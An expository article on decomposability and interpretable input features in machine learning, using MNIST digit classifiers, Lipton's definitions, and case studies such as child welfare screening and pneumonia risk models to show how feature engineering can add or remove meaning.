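# Decomposability and feature engineering in interpretable machine learning

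## A model's parts, and the handwritten digits used as the running example

A machine-learning model is decomposable when a person can give a plain meaning to each of its inputs, each number set in training and each calculation. Feature engineering is the work of turning raw measurements into the inputs a model uses to make predictions. It affects decomposability because a calculation is no easier to explain than the quantities in it. For example, a doctor can follow and dispute a model that adds a patient's age and blood pressure, each multiplied by some weight. If the model instead adds the grey values of two neighbouring pixels in a scan, the doctor has almost no basis for disputing it, even though the arithmetic is the same.

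### Supervised classification

*Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter in an earlier edition of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines supervised learning as using a set of examples with known answers to predict the answer for a new example. In classification, the answer comes from a fixed list of classes. For handwritten digits, each example is a small image, and the classes are the ten digits from 0 to 9.

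A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it gets from an example to an answer, and they are set during training. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the procedure still used to train most neural networks. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the average loss over the training examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. A low error rate on the training examples is weak evidence that the model will do well on new ones, because it may have fit quirks of those particular examples. Researchers therefore report the error rate on a test set, which shares no examples with the training set.

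### Inputs, features, parameters and calculations in three models

A linear classifier is about the simplest model there is. With two classes it needs a single sum, which MIT's *Linear classifiers* (2019), a set of course notes, gives in this form:

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₀

The x's are the features of the example. The θ's are the parameters, which consist of one weight for each feature and a constant θ₀, often called the bias. If the total is above zero, the model predicts one class, and otherwise it predicts the other. To classify ten digits, LeCun and colleagues used ten such sums, one per digit, and chose the digit with the highest total. Their images had 28 by 28 pixels, so each sum had 784 weights and a constant, and the whole model had 7,850 parameters. Its features were its raw inputs, the 784 grey values. Its calculations were multiplications, additions and a final comparison of the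 ten totals.

A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Basic Models for Supervised Learning*, from the same chapter of the earlier Poole and Mackworth edition, defines it as a tree in which each internal node holds a condition that is true or false of the example, with one branch for each outcome. With numerical features, the condition usually compares a single feature with a threshold, for instance "is the digit more than eight pixels wide?" The example follows the branches to a leaf, which holds the predicted class. Training picks the feature and sets the threshold for each question, so the thresholds are parameters, and the only calculation is a comparison. Trees grow quickly with depth. A tree three questions deep can have up to seven questions and eight leaves, which is still too few leaves for each of the ten digits to have its own.

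A neural network arranges many small calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. LeCun and colleagues used an S-shaped curve that flattens out at about 1.7 on one side and −1.7 on the other. Without a nonlinear function, the stack would reduce to a linear classifier, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. One of the networks in the 1998 comparison had a single hidden layer of 300 units. If every unit has a constant, that network has 238,510 parameters for 784-pixel images, about thirty times as many as the linear classifier.

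What counts as a feature is less obvious in a network. The grey values are the features for the first hidden layer, whose outputs are the features for the next layer, and so on up to the final prediction. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* draw a distinction that beginners often miss between the weights, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the units' outputs and differ from one image to the next. The notes compare the weights to a dictionary and the activations to the results of looking something up in it. Explaining a network part by part therefore requires saying both what a unit's weights are set up to detect and what its activation means for a given image.

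The number of parameters in a model can also differ from the number of calculations. LeNet-5, the best known of the networks in the 1998 paper, is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A unit in its first layer takes 25 inputs from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it has 25 weights and a constant. The layer has six such sets of 26 numbers, or 156 parameters. Because the network uses each set at 28 by 28 positions, those 156 parameters account for 122,304 connections. This sharing makes the layer easier to explain, because there are only six detectors to understand, one for each set.

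### Features that people design and features that training produces

A representation is the full set of features that a model, or one of its layers, receives for an example. MIT's notes treat it as the output of a function that turns the raw values into new ones, usually fewer. The same handwritten 7 can be represented as 784 grey values, the 300 activations of a hidden layer, or two measurements made with a ruler.

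For decades people designed that function themselves. LeCun and colleagues describe these older recognition systems as having two modules. A feature extractor, mostly built by hand, reduced the image to a short list of quantities, and a general-purpose classifier learned from those quantities. The extractor contained nearly all the knowledge of the task and took most of the labour to build. The system's accuracy depended largely on whether the designer had thought of good features, and designers had to start over for each new problem.

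The paper also gives an example of what such features can look like. If an image has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and the end of a roughly vertical stroke near the bottom, it shows a seven. Each feature is described in words that anyone can check against the picture. But the example comes from an explanation of convolutional networks, where no person writes the detectors. Training sets all the weights together, from pixels to prediction, and the paper says such networks can be seen as "synthesizing their own feature extractor". Researchers have to investigate whether the learned detectors match stroke ends and corners.

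Poole and Mackworth (2023) write in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the third edition of their textbook, that learned features can beat engineered ones where data are abundant, but may have no interpretation that is easy to explain. Training favours features that reduce the loss by improving the prediction, whether or not people can name them. MIT's notes list five properties of a good representation: interpretability, compactness, retention of the essential information, separation of independent factors (such as a digit's identity and the thickness of its strokes), and usefulness for later tasks. According to the notes, these properties sometimes conflict. Ordinary training for classification directly optimises only usefulness for the task.

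Networks still share some structure with the older systems. Dalhousie University's course page *Principles of Representation Learning* divides a deep model into a learned representation and a simple predictor on top, which may be just a linear classifier. The last step of such a network can have exactly the form of the weighted sum above, but its inputs are activations instead of quantities that a person chose.

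Design and learning are also harder to separate than the two labels suggest. LeNet-5's designers chose to have it work on small patches and reuse its weights across the image, and LeCun and colleagues say that no learning technique succeeds without some prior knowledge of the task. People had also preprocessed the pixels in their comparison a fair amount.

### MNIST

Those pixels come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has been a standard test for machine learning since the mid-1990s. The M stands for "modified", because LeCun, Cortes and Burges adapted the digits from a collection by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. As they explain in *The MNIST Database*, Census Bureau employees wrote NIST's training digits, and high-school students wrote its test digits, which were much messier. A model could do badly on the test set merely because its training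 set contained no students' handwriting. So the researchers mixed the two sources half and half, and made sure that nobody's handwriting appeared in both the training set and the test set.

The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labeled with a digit from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Each number gives a pixel's darkness, from 0 for white background to 255 for black ink.

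The original images were pure black and white. The creators scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, and smoothing during scaling produced the greys along the edges of the strokes. They then placed the digit in the 28 by 28 grid with its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, in the middle.

Both steps affect the design of features for these images. Scaling removes differences in the size of the original handwriting. Most digits are taller than they are wide, so most end up about 20 pixels high, and a feature such as "height" varies little between them. Centring changes which part of a stroke lands on which pixel. A 7 has much of its ink in the top bar, so centring the ink moves the whole figure down the grid. LeCun and colleagues note that some methods, particularly those that compare an image with stored templates, make fewer errors when the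 digit is centred by its bounding box instead of its ink.

The sensitivity goes further than one might expect. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, set out to reconstruct the exact preparation steps, which had been lost, by matching MNIST images to their NIST originals pixel by pixel. They found a rounding error in the final centring: on average the centre of mass sits half a pixel away from the true middle. When they trained on correctly centred images, performance on the standard test set became substantially worse. A model that works on "raw" pixels is thus tuned in part to a slip in somebody's code from 1994 or earlier. (They also traced the test images to their writers and found the students' half first and the census half second. The database's own page gives the opposite order, so anyone who tests on only the first few thousand images gets the harder ones.)

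MNIST has long left little room for improvement in accuracy. The creators' page lists a 2012 committee of 35 networks with an error rate of 0.23%. Many researchers also consider the dataset overused, since hundreds of publications have reported results on the same 10,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou checked the effect of this reuse by reconstructing another 50,000 test digits that the creators never released. Error rates were slightly higher on the new digits, but the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same. So a comparison between two models on MNIST still deserves some trust, and more than the exact error rate of either model does.

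The benchmark's age is not a serious drawback for questions about interpretability, because anyone who can read digits knows the task well. If someone claims that a feature measures the slant of a stroke or the presence of a loop, a reader can test the claim by glancing at a few dozen images. Most readers couldn't do the same for a feature computed from a chest scan or a bank's loan records.

### One digit, described in different ways

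A small calculation makes the terms concrete. The numbers are invented. Take an image of a 0 and, to keep the sum short, only three of its pixels: one in the centre, one halfway down the left side and one at the top. Divide the grey values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The centre of a 0 is empty, so its value is 0.0. The left-hand pixel is 0.9 and the top pixel 0.8. A linear classifier might then compute:

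score for "0" = 0.1 + (−2.0 × 0.0) + (1.0 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4

score for "1" = 0.2 + (2.0 × 0.0) + (−1.0 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.8) = −0.3

The model predicts 0. The grey values are the inputs and also the features, and the weights and constants are the parameters.

We can also describe the same digit by two designed features, its number of closed loops (1) and its width divided by its height (0.7).

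score for "0" = −1.0 + (1.5 × 1) + (1.0 × 0.7) = 1.2

score for "1" = 2.0 + (−2.0 × 1) + (−1.0 × 0.7) = −0.7

The model again predicts 0, with the same arithmetic. But the largest positive term in the score for "0" now stands for "the digit has a closed loop", which most people would accept as a reason. In the pixel version, that term stands for "there is ink halfway down the left side", which is also true of a 6.

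The designed features lose some of the information in the 784 grey values. A 0, a 6 and a 9 each have one loop and are about equally wide, so no choice of weights will reliably tell them apart. Somebody also has to write the program that counts loops, and a 0 written in a hurry with a small gap at the top has no loop to count.

A model can also learn two numbers to describe each image. MIT's notes plot these numbers for an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image through a narrow layer, here with only two units, and then rebuilds it. Images of the same digit end up close together in the plot, although the training used no labels. Nobody chose what either number should measure, so a person has to find out by varying one, holding the other fixed and watching how the rebuilt digit changes.

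## What decomposability requires

A classifier that used only the autoencoder's two numbers would be so small that a person could work out its prediction by hand in seconds. They still couldn't explain the prediction, because nobody knows what the numbers measure. Such a model lacks what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called decomposability, which means that each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) "admits an intuitive explanation". He argued that researchers called models "interpretable" without defining the word, and that it covered several different properties, including decomposability. The later version of the paper in *Communications of the ACM* keeps the definition of decomposability almost word for word.

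Lipton illustrates the definition with a tree node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and with the weights of a linear model, which people can describe as strengths of association between a feature and the label. He notes that the definition also requires each input to be interpretable on its own, so a model with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, however simple its form.

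People who sort models by family tend to overlook that decomposability depends on the inputs. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and labelled each method with one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. They classed linear regression as decomposable regardless of what the dataset's columns contain, and did the same for polynomial regression, although it multiplies features together. With ten features and products of up to three at a time, polynomial regression has 285 terms, one of which might be age squared times blood pressure. Billa and colleagues concede that the extra terms reduce transparency. On Lipton's definition, knowing a model's family does little to establish whether it is decomposable, because the same linear formula can meet the definition on one dataset and fail it on another.

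### Intelligibility, and what counts as a part

Lipton equates decomposability with the "intelligibility" described by Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. They wanted users to understand how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and so they studied generalized additive models, which have this form:

g(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

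Each f, called a shape function, can be any curve but depends on only one feature, and g is a fixed function that converts the prediction y to the scale of the total, for example from a probability to a score. In a dataset on concrete strength, Lou and colleagues found that strength rose almost linearly with the amount of cement, while the curves for water and age were much less regular. A reader can look at each curve separately because the model only adds the results.

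The two ideas are close but not quite the same. Lou and colleagues treat intelligibility as a matter of degree, giving linear models three plus signs, additive models two, and large ensembles of trees one. Lipton's definition reads as all or nothing because it uses the word "each". Lou and colleagues also assume that the features' meanings are clear, which is harmless for features like cement and water.

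The larger difference concerns the size of a part. Their best-performing method builds every curve out of many small trees, fitted in batches of 100. Nobody would want to explain each threshold in those trees, so the model fails on a strict reading of "each parameter". But users don't need the thresholds, because the finished curve contains everything the trees contribute. Billa and colleagues accept this reasoning and count such models as decomposable. That seems right, but it means that someone has to choose the parts before checking whether each has an explanation.

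### Simulatability, algorithmic transparency and explanation after the fact

A model is simulatable, in Lipton's terms, if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. Later work sets different limits. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) treats a linear regression on two variables, or a tree with four leaves, as simulatable by a person of normal cognition. Billa and colleagues apply the term to trees up to six questions deep, which can have 64 leaves. The linear digit classifier from the 1998 comparison is not simulatable by either standard, because it needs 7,840 multiplications per image, which would take a person about 22 hours at ten seconds each.

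Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton notes that for a linear model, we can know the shape of the error surface and prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. This also requires that no feature duplicates the others. He found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Billa and colleagues use the same phrase for models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to inspection. Taken literally, that definition would include any neural network with published weights, so Lipton's is more useful.

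Post-hoc interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour after the fact, without changing the model. For a network that reads digits, one might show the training images whose hidden-layer representations are most similar to the input's, or a map of the pixels that most affect the score. Lipton thinks such explanations can be informative without revealing the mechanism. They can also mislead, since changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. He adds that people explain their own decisions in this way, and that attributing admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" has often disguised discrimination.

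### Four hard cases

In practice, a model can have some of these properties and lack others. The table below applies Lipton's definitions to four models that he did not work through himself. It has no column for post-hoc explanation because any of the four models could be explained that way.

| Model | Decomposable? | Simulatable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with a million nodes, each a plain medical question | Yes | Not as a whole; for one patient, yes, if the tree is balanced | Not with the usual training |
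| Linear model with two weights, on unnamed features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, on named measurements | Mostly; the distance needs a justification | Only with few stored examples | Yes, trivially |
| Neural network with two named inputs and three hidden units | Inputs yes; hidden units usually no | Yes, with a calculator | No |

In a balanced tree with a million nodes, each patient meets only about twenty questions. A doctor could quickly follow one patient's path but could never survey the whole tree. Lipton noted this difference between tree size and path length, and suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes. The usual training method picks the most helpful question at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best overall tree. Billa and colleagues also tested a method that searches for provably optimal trees, which took up to a hundred times as much computation.

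By contrast, the two-weight linear model, 0.3 + 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂, is easy to compute but impossible to dispute without knowing what x₁ represents.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples instead of learning weights, and gives a new case the most common class among the few stored cases most similar to it. If the inputs are age and blood pressure, the distance between cases needs explaining. Whoever scales the features decides whether a gap of ten years counts as much as a gap of ten units of pressure, often without a medical reason. Billa and colleagues defend the method as interpretable because the nearest examples fully determine each prediction. Showing a user those examples therefore describes the actual mechanism, whereas with a neural network it is only an explanation after the fact. Size is still a problem, because comparing one handwritten digit with all 60,000 MNIST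 training images takes about 47 million pixel comparisons.

The small network has 13 parameters: two weights and a constant for each hidden unit, and three weights and a constant for the output. One hidden unit might compute 0.4 × age − 0.7 × blood pressure + 12 and pass the result through an S-shaped curve. The arithmetic is simple, but doctors have no name for the resulting quantity. Lipton's remark that a deep tree could count as less transparent than a compact network is true of simulatability, but the enormous tree is more decomposable than the small network.

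### Modularity and the place of feature engineering

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call a model modular if a meaningful portion of its prediction-making process can be interpreted independently. This is much looser than Lipton's test, which applies to each part of the model. A neural network with one component that people can read might be modular and still fail Lipton's test. Murdoch and colleagues mention attention mechanisms (which weight some parts of the input more heavily than others) under this heading, but grant that these mechanisms give only limited insight.

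Their main example passes both tests. Researchers predicted the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients from 46 features, such as age, heart rate and white blood cell count. They used an additive model with some extra terms for pairs of features, so they could plot each term as a curve or a heatmap. When they inspected the terms, they found that the model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma are actually at higher risk, but hospitals had treated them so aggressively that they died less often than other patients, and the model had learned that pattern. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit would have given asthmatic patients low priority. Reading one term on its own exposed the problem, but the explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

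Murdoch and colleagues also list feature engineering as a route to interpretability, which seems to directly contradict Lipton. In one of their examples, researchers had to tell clouds from ice in satellite images of the Arctic. After exploring the data and talking to climate scientists, they designed three features, and a simple classifier using them agreed well with expert labels. In another example, an algorithm produced the features by breaking images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos into 21 recurring patterns. Biologists could interpret the patterns as regions that later develop into organs.

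The two positions mostly don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of engineered features. Lipton objects to features that have lost the meaning of the original measurements, while Murdoch and colleagues recommend features that are more meaningful than the measurements. Whether a feature is engineered therefore can't be the test for decomposability.

### "Intuitive" for whom?

Murdoch and colleagues reprint a list of seven if-then rules, learned from the records of 12,586 patients, for estimating the risk of a stroke within a year of a heart-rhythm diagnosis. The top rule assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with hemiplegia. A cardiologist can easily understand that rule, but many patients will not know that hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, so whether the input is interpretable may depend on the reader.

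What decomposability requires depends on the audience. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability is relative to a particular audience rather than intrinsic to a model, and that audiences such as engineers, users and the people affected by decisions have different goals. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, describes an interpretable model much as Lipton does, as one that people can break into components and assign a meaning to each, and adds that the result has to suit its audience. In their framework, Murdoch and colleagues count an interpretation as relevant only if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem at hand.

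This is a fair objection to Lipton's wording, which could be fixed by naming the audience, as in "decomposable for cardiologists". But the property still isn't a matter of taste. A patient can learn what hemiplegia means in one sentence, whereas if the meaning of x₁ has been lost, nobody can explain it and the model isn't decomposable for any audience.

### Simple parts that explain little

Even when the audience is fixed, a harder problem is that understanding a model's parts may not help people understand the whole. In the blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model*, Jessica Hullman (2021) responded to a colleague's argument that prediction models are abstractions, and that people can understand abstractions even when they cannot understand reality. She agreed that a node in a neural network is a fairly simple abstraction, a linear regression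 inside a nonlinear function, but doubted that thinking at that level is a useful way to understand the much more complex behaviour of the whole network.

Each of the 300 hidden units in the digit network described earlier multiplies 784 grey values by 784 weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Anyone who has finished school can follow this description, but it fits all 300 units, so it doesn't explain why the network classified this image as a 7. If it counts as an intuitive explanation, every neural network is decomposable and the term is useless.

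Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a more exact way to rule such descriptions out. They note that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, and they impose two requirements in response. A description must be detailed enough that a reader could rebuild from it what the part computes, to within a chosen tolerance ε:

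distance(what the part computes, what the reader rebuilds) ≤ ε

Among the descriptions that meet this condition, the shortest is best. A list of the hidden unit's 785 numbers would let a reader rebuild it perfectly, but the list is too long to be useful to a person. "Responds to a horizontal stroke near the top" is short, but it meets the condition only if the unit behaves that way on the images that matter. If no short description of a unit is accurate enough, the unit has no good explanation as a part, even if its arithmetic is easy.

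### From the parts to the whole

Even when every part has a good description, how easily a person can understand the whole depends on how the model combines the parts. In an additive model this is easy, because the prediction is the sum of the parts' contributions. It is harder in the million-node tree, where a question such as "is the patient over 70?" may follow nineteen others and so apply to very few patients. The same question may also raise the predicted risk on one branch and lower it on another. A person could therefore understand every question in the tree and still not know which patients it predicts to be at high risk.

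Gauderis and colleagues think neural networks show the limits of explaining a whole by its smallest pieces, because researchers know the low-level components completely and the behaviour is still opaque. They propose compositionality, the principle that the meaning of the whole should follow from the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Formally, they separate a model's structure (which parts it has and how they connect) from what each part computes. An interpretation has to describe each part through both the structure and the part's behaviour, and the two descriptions must agree, so a unit labelled "loop detector" in the structure must actually detect loops.

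Decomposability therefore depends on how one divides the model into parts. Suppose a network without nonlinear functions computes the sum of age (a) and blood pressure (b), and their difference, a − b, then adds three times the sum to twice the difference. These intermediate quantities mean nothing to a doctor. But 3(a + b) + 2(a − b) equals 5a + b, so the same model is also a weighted sum of age and blood pressure, and in that form every part has a meaning. Gauderis and colleagues call this kind of rewriting compressive refinement, and treat the search for an interpretation as a search for the form of a model that has the simplest explanation. With nonlinear functions between the steps, such a simple rewriting may not exist.

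Lipton's definition can accommodate most of this if each part has, for a named audience, a description that is short, accurate enough to predict what the part does, and able to be combined with the others into an account of the whole. This is stricter than his wording, but closer to what people seem to want when they ask for decomposable models. It is still imprecise because the complexity of an explanation depends on the reader, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. To avoid relying on human judges, they estimate complexity from the model's own structure, and they derive a condition under which compressing that structure guarantees a more concise explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether readers find that explanation clearer.

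Other recent proposals start from what a definition of interpretability should be useful for. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue that existing definitions give no guidance on how to design an interpretable model, and propose a general one that they say covers the informal notions in use. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues for a definition based on symmetries, which are changes that leave some property intact, as a quarter turn leaves a square looking the same. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) ties assumptions about interpretability to symmetries that engineers can test for, or build into a model's architecture or training.

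None of these has become the standard. Billa and colleagues did not try to measure interpretability in their comparison because there was no accepted metric, so they used proxies such as tree size. They also cite an earlier study whose criteria ranked decision trees low, which few people in the field would expect.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would instead judge the work by how far its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. The pneumonia model does well by that measure because a readable term led researchers to correct a dangerous error. The million-node tree is also decomposable, but it would do well only if it helped someone find such an error.

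## When an input feature is interpretable

Decomposability requires every input to have a meaning that the model's audience can state. A model used by child welfare screeners in Colorado nearly met that requirement, but its explanations still confused them. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 screeners and supervisors. Their teams spend five to ten minutes on each report of possible abuse before deciding whether to investigate. The model was a lasso regression, a linear model whose training sets many weights to exactly zero. It had 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and court cases. It predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years, and converted the result to a score from 1 to 20.

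### Plain wording that still confused people

The researchers showed screeners how much each feature had raised or lowered a child's score. They calculated these contributions with SHAP, a method based on game theory. For a linear model with independent features, it reduces to this formula:

contribution = weight × (value − average value)

A contribution therefore compares the child with the average child in the data. If each past referral has a weight of 0.2 and the average is four referrals, a child with three gets 0.2 × (3 − 4) = −0.2, so three past referrals lower the score. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* mentions this case. A screener who knows exactly what a referral is can still misread the result.

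Thirteen screeners then used the explanations to judge simulated cases. One noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents had considerably lowered a child's risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". The screener knew what the feature referred to but saw no reason for its effect. (One guess is that the county holds fewer details on families it has seldom dealt with, but the researchers don't offer an explanation.)

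Other problems came from how the model's features were encoded. Screeners found "true" and "false" hard to interpret and wanted ordinary statements such as "no perpetrator named". The model also had the child's age as a number and a separate yes-or-no feature for each age group, so an age group could contribute a lot while the numeric age contributed almost nothing. The researchers merged the age groups into one feature, added up their contributions, reworded the true-or-false features and showed only ten features by default.

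The same team later wrote that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The screeners' comments only partly support this. Of the 12 reasons for low trust that the 2021 paper tabulates, two concerned confusing information, three concerned an important fact that the model didn't use, and three concerned a score that contradicted the screener's judgement. The study also couldn't measure whether clearer features led to better decisions, because the feature values were synthetic.

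### Several properties under one name

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) concluded that "interpretable" was too vague and divided the term into several properties. It drew on the child welfare work and on projects in online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring.

A feature is readable if it uses only words and codes that its users know, which rules out "x12" and "M_miss_DOB". It is human-worded if it is phrased the way users would naturally say it, such as "the child has no siblings" instead of "child has siblings: false". It is understandable if it refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about. The logarithm of humidity is readable because the words describe the calculation, but most people couldn't reason about it.

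A feature is meaningful, in the narrow sense used here, if users have reason to believe that it is related to what the model predicts. The missing dates of birth were understandable but not meaningful. An abstract concept combines several measurements into something users already have a name for, such as a student's "participation", computed from hours of video watched and homework attempts.

A feature is trackable if users can trace it to the raw data behind it, and simulatable if they know enough to recompute it. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could be the slope of a trend line or the latest grade minus the average. (Lipton's simulatability concerns a whole model, whereas this property belongs to a single feature.)

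Developers need other things from a feature. It should be predictive, meaning it correlates with the target. It must be model-compatible, meaning the model can accept it without an error, and ideally model-ready, meaning it is in the final form developers intended for training.

Zytek and colleagues illustrate most of these properties with an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed. Its features include "Quality", a score computed from other features, and x12, an engineered feature with no description.

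| Property | Quality | Horsepower | Colour | Normalised horsepower | "Colour is blue" | x12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human-worded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meaningful | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Abstract concept | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Predictive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
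| Model-compatible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model-ready | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two columns are the same. Normalising horsepower makes it model-ready, but few people can reason about a horsepower of 0.6. Anyone can say what colour means, but a linear regression can't take the word "red" as an input, and colour doesn't help to predict speed. The feature x12 meets all of a developer's needs but is of no use to a driver. Some entries are debatable, since most people could surely reason about whether a car is blue, and "normalised horsepower" is an odd example of natural wording.

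Quality has all eight properties, but Zytek and colleagues classify it as neither trackable nor simulatable, because users see the score without seeing the inputs used to compute it. Whoever writes the formula can therefore hide inputs in it. In the paper's example, a model uses race to predict whether someone will reoffend. A developer could fold race into a concept named "socioeconomic factors", and explanations would no longer reveal the effect of race.

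For decomposability, the inputs have to be readable and understandable to the audience, but they don't have to be meaningful in the taxonomy's sense. A model that used the missing dates of birth could be fully decomposable and still puzzle a screener. Removing every feature that users find implausible would reduce the puzzlement, but Zytek and colleagues concede that it could prevent a model from finding real patterns that nobody expected. It could also remove useful warnings, such as the surprising effect of asthma that exposed the error in the pneumonia model.

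The properties that matter most depend on the user. According to Zytek and colleagues, child welfare screeners need features that are meaningful, understandable and human-worded, because they trust their existing way of deciding and want to use the model to find what they have missed. People who want to learn something new about their field may need only understandable features.

### How researchers have used the term

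Zytek and colleagues also reviewed papers published since 2015 in 19 leading conferences and journals. They found 106 that mentioned machine learning and interpretable features, or an equivalent phrase such as "understandable features", compared with 13,104 that mentioned machine learning and features of any kind. Forty-nine of the 106 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 30 gave even a brief definition or measure of interpretability. The search would have missed papers that discussed the same idea under another name.

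Seven of the 30 defined interpretable features as those that people had chosen or designed, or similar features. Work by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), which the review discusses, gives a reason to doubt this definition. They asked people to classify images using only the patches that either other people or a model had selected as most important. The patches that people had selected were not necessarily more helpful than the model's.

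Only one of the 106 papers directly measured how interpretable features were in a user study. Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2017) gave 35 online workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data. In the taxonomy's terms, this measures whether a feature is simulatable. A person could calculate x12 correctly by following its formula without knowing what x12 represents.

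### Transformations that remove meaning and transformations that restore it

Many features lose their meaning when developers prepare them for the model. Zytek and colleagues show this with data on Roosevelt National Forest. Each example describes a 30-by-30-metre patch of land, and the task is to predict the type of tree cover.

Standardisation, a common way of scaling a feature, subtracts the average from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Elevations of 3,179, 3,123 and 2,157 metres become 0.784, 0.584 and −2.87. These figures imply an average of about 2,960 metres and a standard deviation of about 280. Anyone who has those two numbers can recover the original elevations, because 0.784 × 280 + 2,960 is about 3,180.

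One-hot encoding turns a category into several yes-or-no features. The forest has four wilderness areas, so the single entry "Rawah" becomes one "true" value and three "false" values. The encoding is equally easy to reverse.

Since both steps are reversible, a model can work with the encoded values while its users see the originals. *Pyreal* (2023) describes software that converts explanations in this way. The MIT lecture *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* shows it applied to a model of Californian house prices, where it merges the one-hot features for distance from the ocean into one feature, converts scaled incomes back to dollars, and replaces latitude and longitude with the name of a city. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may describe the model less faithfully when it uses features other than the model's own.

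Other transformations discard information, so no formula can reverse them. Imputation, for example, fills a gap in the data with an estimate, often the average of the known values. The satellite experts had trouble with charts that didn't distinguish real readings from filled-in ones. Marking each estimate when it is made fixes this, since afterwards it looks like any other number.

Binning replaces a number with a range. Dividing the forest's elevations into ranges of equal width produces categories such as "2,525 to 3,192 metres", which don't correspond to anything meaningful. Semantic binning uses boundaries that already matter to people in the field, such as the one between the foothills and the subalpine zone. Either way the model loses the exact elevation, but an ecologist can reason about "subalpine". The screeners likewise relied on age groups that followed child development, such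 as infant and toddler. For some purposes an age group is easier to use than an exact age, provided the model doesn't also split it into several true-or-false features.

### When experts prefer the raw records

Averages and totals also discard information that several groups of experts wanted. In the cybersecurity project, a model was used to detect computers infected with software that generates many web domains and tries to contact them until it reaches one the attacker has registered. The model's features summarised each computer's activity, for example by its number of failed lookups or by how random the domain names looked. Zytek and colleagues report that security analysts found the relevant log entries more useful than these features, because they had to investigate the specific domains to decide whether an attack was real.

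The surgery project gave a similar result. Six clinicians, averaging 17.5 years' experience, used models that predicted complications after heart surgery. They found features such as the average heart rate less useful than the original signal. A steady pulse of 80 and a pulse that swings between 50 and 110 can have the same average, but a doctor would treat the two patients differently.

Raw data are not always the better choice, however. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, contrasts the clinicians with learning scientists, who preferred "participation" to separate counts such as the number of forum posts. Pulse signals and logs were meaningful to the clinicians and analysts because they already worked with them, whereas a single pixel is also raw data but means little to anyone. The clinicians and analysts also did not necessarily need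 the model to use different inputs, since linking each average to the signal behind it makes the feature trackable without changing the model.

### Columns that nobody outside can interpret

Principal component analysis removes more meaning than scaling does. It replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, chosen so that a few sums capture most of the variation in the data. In the forest example, the first two components for one patch are −1.965 and 2.265. A sum that mixes elevation with shade has no natural unit, and few people would have a name for it. MIT's lecture shows a decision tree for house prices that uses such components. Every node is a simple yes-or-no question, but readers learn almost nothing about house prices from the answers.

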